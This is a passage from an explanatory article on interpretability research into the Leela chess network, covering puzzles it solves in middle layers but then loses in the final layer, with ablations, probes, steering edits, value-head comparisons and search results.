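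In 63.4% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the solution is still present after the last layer's attention step, and the final feed-forward step then displaces it. The correct first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead.

### Whether the earlier layers are just lucky

Some forgotten puzzles are surely accidents, because an earlier layer can rank the correct move first by chance. Suppose Leela can't solve a certain puzzle, and each of the 14 layers before the last has an independent 5% chance of ranking the correct move first. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Real layers aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower.

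A bias toward captures would make such accidents more common, because a layer that favors captures and checks will find many puzzle solutions. In the back-rank example, the two queen captures together already have 93% of the probability at layer 0, when the network has calculated almost nothing.

The requirement that Leela give the later moves more than 50% probability doesn't exclude lucky guesses either. Leela assigns those probabilities when it receives the later positions as input, so it may find a mate in one that it hadn't computed two moves earlier.

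Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested whether look-ahead contributes to the solutions. As before, patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect on the correct first move. They counted look-ahead as present if this effect exceeded 95% of the effects of patching a random square, and found it in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. On forgotten puzzles, the researchers gave the probe the correct first move's landing square, since Leela would have chosen a different move. The result therefore shows that the third move can be decoded when the correct first move is already known.

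A more direct test was to cut the attention link from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers used 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move led at layer 13, and counted how often it lost the lead:

| Links cut | Correct move loses the lead at layer 13 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The look-ahead link in layer 12 | 29.9 |
| All 4,095 other links in the same head | 9.8 |
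| Only the strongest other link in that head | 5.8 |
| The look-ahead links in two heads, in layers 12 and 13 | 44.4 |
| The strongest other link in each of those two heads | 7.5 |

The second head is one of four further candidates that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* identified. Two of the four had no visible effect on forgotten puzzles.

These results rule out luck as a general explanation, but they don't establish that the network calculated the solution to every forgotten puzzle. The correct move leads at layer 13 in 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles. Cutting both links removes it from the lead in 32.2% of these, compared with 8.4% for the control. Subtracting the control leaves about 900 puzzles, a tenth of the whole set, where the lead clearly depends on the look-ahead links. Sandmann and colleagues point out that such figures are lower bounds, because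 the information can also reach the first move's square by other routes. The true share could be much higher, but the experiments don't measure it.

### Information that affects the output but doesn't decide it

Cutting the layer 12 link also changes the final output, lowering the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of forgotten puzzles. In one puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, but Leela gives the highest probability to retreating the queen to c8. Cutting the link lowers the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead information was therefore raising the probability of the right move, but Leela would have retreated the queen with or without it.

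A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy head chooses between a sacrifice and a quiet move:

score of the sacrifice = 2L − 1.5

score of the quiet move = 1

L is 1 if the network has found a mate after the sacrifice and 0 otherwise. The −1.5 stands for everything that counts against giving up material. When L is 1, the sacrifice scores 0.5 and the quiet move scores 1, so the sacrifice gets a probability of 38%. If we set L to 0, that probability drops to 8%. A probe can decode L perfectly and an ablation shows that the network uses it, yet the network plays the quiet move whether L is 1 or 0.

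The network can therefore use information without that information determining its move. The chosen move also depends on how strongly everything else affects the scores.

### Whether the network reads what the lens shows

Leela passes layer 10's activations to layer 11, which may process them quite differently from the policy head. No component of the network uses the move that the lens extracts from them. Even at layer 13, the lens shows a partial result. A move may rank first in that result without the network ever having selected it, so "override" is a somewhat misleading word for what the last layer does.

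The claim that Leela had a solution and then lost it depends on the lens, unlike the evidence for use, which comes from the change in the network's real output when the link is cut. Sandmann and colleagues justify the lens by noting that each layer adds to the previous layer's activations, which encourages all layers to represent information in a similar form. The steady rise in playing strength also supports the lens, since meaningless readings wouldn't produce better and better chess.

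A decoder can be trained to translate each layer's activations into the final layer's form. It is usually trained to reproduce the network's final output, and Sandmann and colleagues point out that this would penalise the disagreements with that output that define forgotten puzzles. The decoder could instead be trained on the moves a search recommends. That would make it less biased toward the network's mistakes, but the decoder might then solve some puzzles itself.

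### The preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues compared how each layer's move probabilities would change Stockfish's concept scores on average, to find out what displaces the solutions. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The last layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

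They then steered Leela against these late preferences. For each concept, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases this average change under the final move probabilities, then averaged that direction over squares and positions. The best edit countered the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It changed the activations after layer 13 by half their average size on every square, and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in a set not used to choose the edit.

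Leela fails every puzzle in that set, so steering can only improve its score there. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering let Leela solve 519 that it had failed, but made it fail about 1.5% of those it had solved (129 puzzles). When the researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

As a control, the researchers tested 50 random directions with the same choice of strengths, and the safety-related edits did much better. This is a weak control, however, because the concept directions are calculated to have a strong effect on the move probabilities. Stockfish's other concepts are a more useful comparison, since their directions are calculated the same way. Many of them also improved the solve rate, but less than the safety-related concepts did. When the researchers used the data to choose the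 concept, layer and strength, a safety-related concept came out best in all 200 random splits.

The edit may still work just by making captures and checks more likely. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Concepts that distinguished these moves better also tended to steer better, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 for two measures of success. But three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this correlation would predict. The exception was the safety of the player's own king, which helped only in the last layers.

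This makes it less likely that move type is the whole explanation, but a more direct control would steer toward captures and checks without using a safety concept. If that recovered as many puzzles, Leela's mistakes might come from a bias toward quiet moves, safe or not.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, and 62.4% of the forgotten ones in the general set. These percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 additional solutions came from puzzles where the lens had not decoded the right move at any layer, so the edit does more than recover solutions the lens had already detected. It may make Leela play more aggressively in general, which would help with puzzles because their solutions are often forcing moves. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles favour such moves by design. In ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail, the same edit might hurt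 Leela's play more than it helps.

Steering at a much earlier layer provides better evidence that the last layer is responsible. An edit at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set, but the lens showed little change in the correct move's probability through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. The edit therefore seems to work mainly by weakening whatever displaces the solution. The researchers don't know which components displace it, and they ran these causal tests on only one network.

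### What the value head predicts

If we run Leela on the position after each possible move, the value head usually identifies the solution. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move higher than the one after Leela's preferred move. In the back-rank example, it gives White a 100.0% chance of winning after the queen takes on c8 and 0.3% after the queen takes on a7.

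This looks like a contradiction between the two heads, but they are evaluating different inputs. The policy head receives the puzzle position, while the value head receives a position where the difficult move is already on the board. On the same input, the two heads agree. The table shows the average probabilities of winning from the value head:

| Puzzles | At the puzzle position (%) | After the correct move (%) |
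| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten | 21.6 | 75.6 |
| Solved | 63.0 | 88.6 |

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether Leela's evaluation matches the moves it is likely to play. If it does, the win probability Leela predicts at the puzzle position should equal the average of its predictions after each move, weighted by how likely it is to choose that move. For forgotten puzzles, this average is 23.0%, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. More than half of the average comes from the correct move, to which Leela assigns an average probability of 16.9%.

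The value head's estimate is therefore roughly right for Leela playing its own moves, but too low for best play. The network can represent part of a winning line and still evaluate a win as unlikely. A researcher who decoded only the evaluation would miss the combination, and might wrongly conclude from the third move alone that the network evaluates the position as winning.

### Adding search

Training probably didn't reward the mistakes that Leela's policy head makes on the forgotten puzzles. The policy head learns to match the results of search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces its training targets on each puzzle. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favored the solution. The mistakes more likely come from a preference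 that works well in ordinary positions and carries over to unusual ones.

Search also corrects most of the mistakes during play. The researchers compared the normal engine with a version whose policy comes from layer 13 through the lens, while its value head still uses the full network. The table shows how often each found the first move of forgotten puzzles, in percent:

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Layer 13 policy |
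| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

The search succeeds because the value head rates the position as winning once the correct move is on the board. The layer 13 policy finds that move sooner, which is some evidence that the lens extracts useful information. But the comparison favours the layer 13 policy, since the set contains only puzzles where the final layer fails.

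On solved puzzles, the layer 13 policy finds 76.7% of the solutions without search, compared with 100% for the final layer. Across both sets, the final layer replaces a wrong top move from layer 13 with the correct one in about 5,500 puzzles, and replaces a correct top move with a wrong one in about 3,800. The final layer therefore helps more often than it hurts even on these puzzles, and removing it would make Leela a much weaker player.

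### Predicting a move from a probe

In the two sets together, the correct move ranks first at layer 13 in about 21,900 puzzles, and Leela plays it in about 18,100 of them. Someone who predicted from layer 13 that Leela would play the correct move in these puzzles would be right 83% of the time, even though only one layer remains before the output. The figure depends on how the researchers selected the puzzles, but it gives an idea of how much a single layer can change.

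A probe for part of the solution, such as the third move or a mate threat, is even weaker evidence of which move the network will play. It detects one consideration, but the move depends on how the network weighs that consideration against all the others, and the probe's accuracy doesn't measure that weight. To find out whether the probe predicts moves, we'd have to compare its output with the moves the network plays, including in positions where the concept favours a sacrifice and other considerations favour a quiet move.

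The move a network plays also may not reveal what it has computed. In at least some of the forgotten puzzles, Leela represented the decisive later move and used it in its computation, although someone who saw only the moves it played would conclude that it had missed the combination.

The solution a probe finds in a forgotten puzzle predicts the network's own move poorly but the full engine's move very well, because search recovers nearly all of these solutions.
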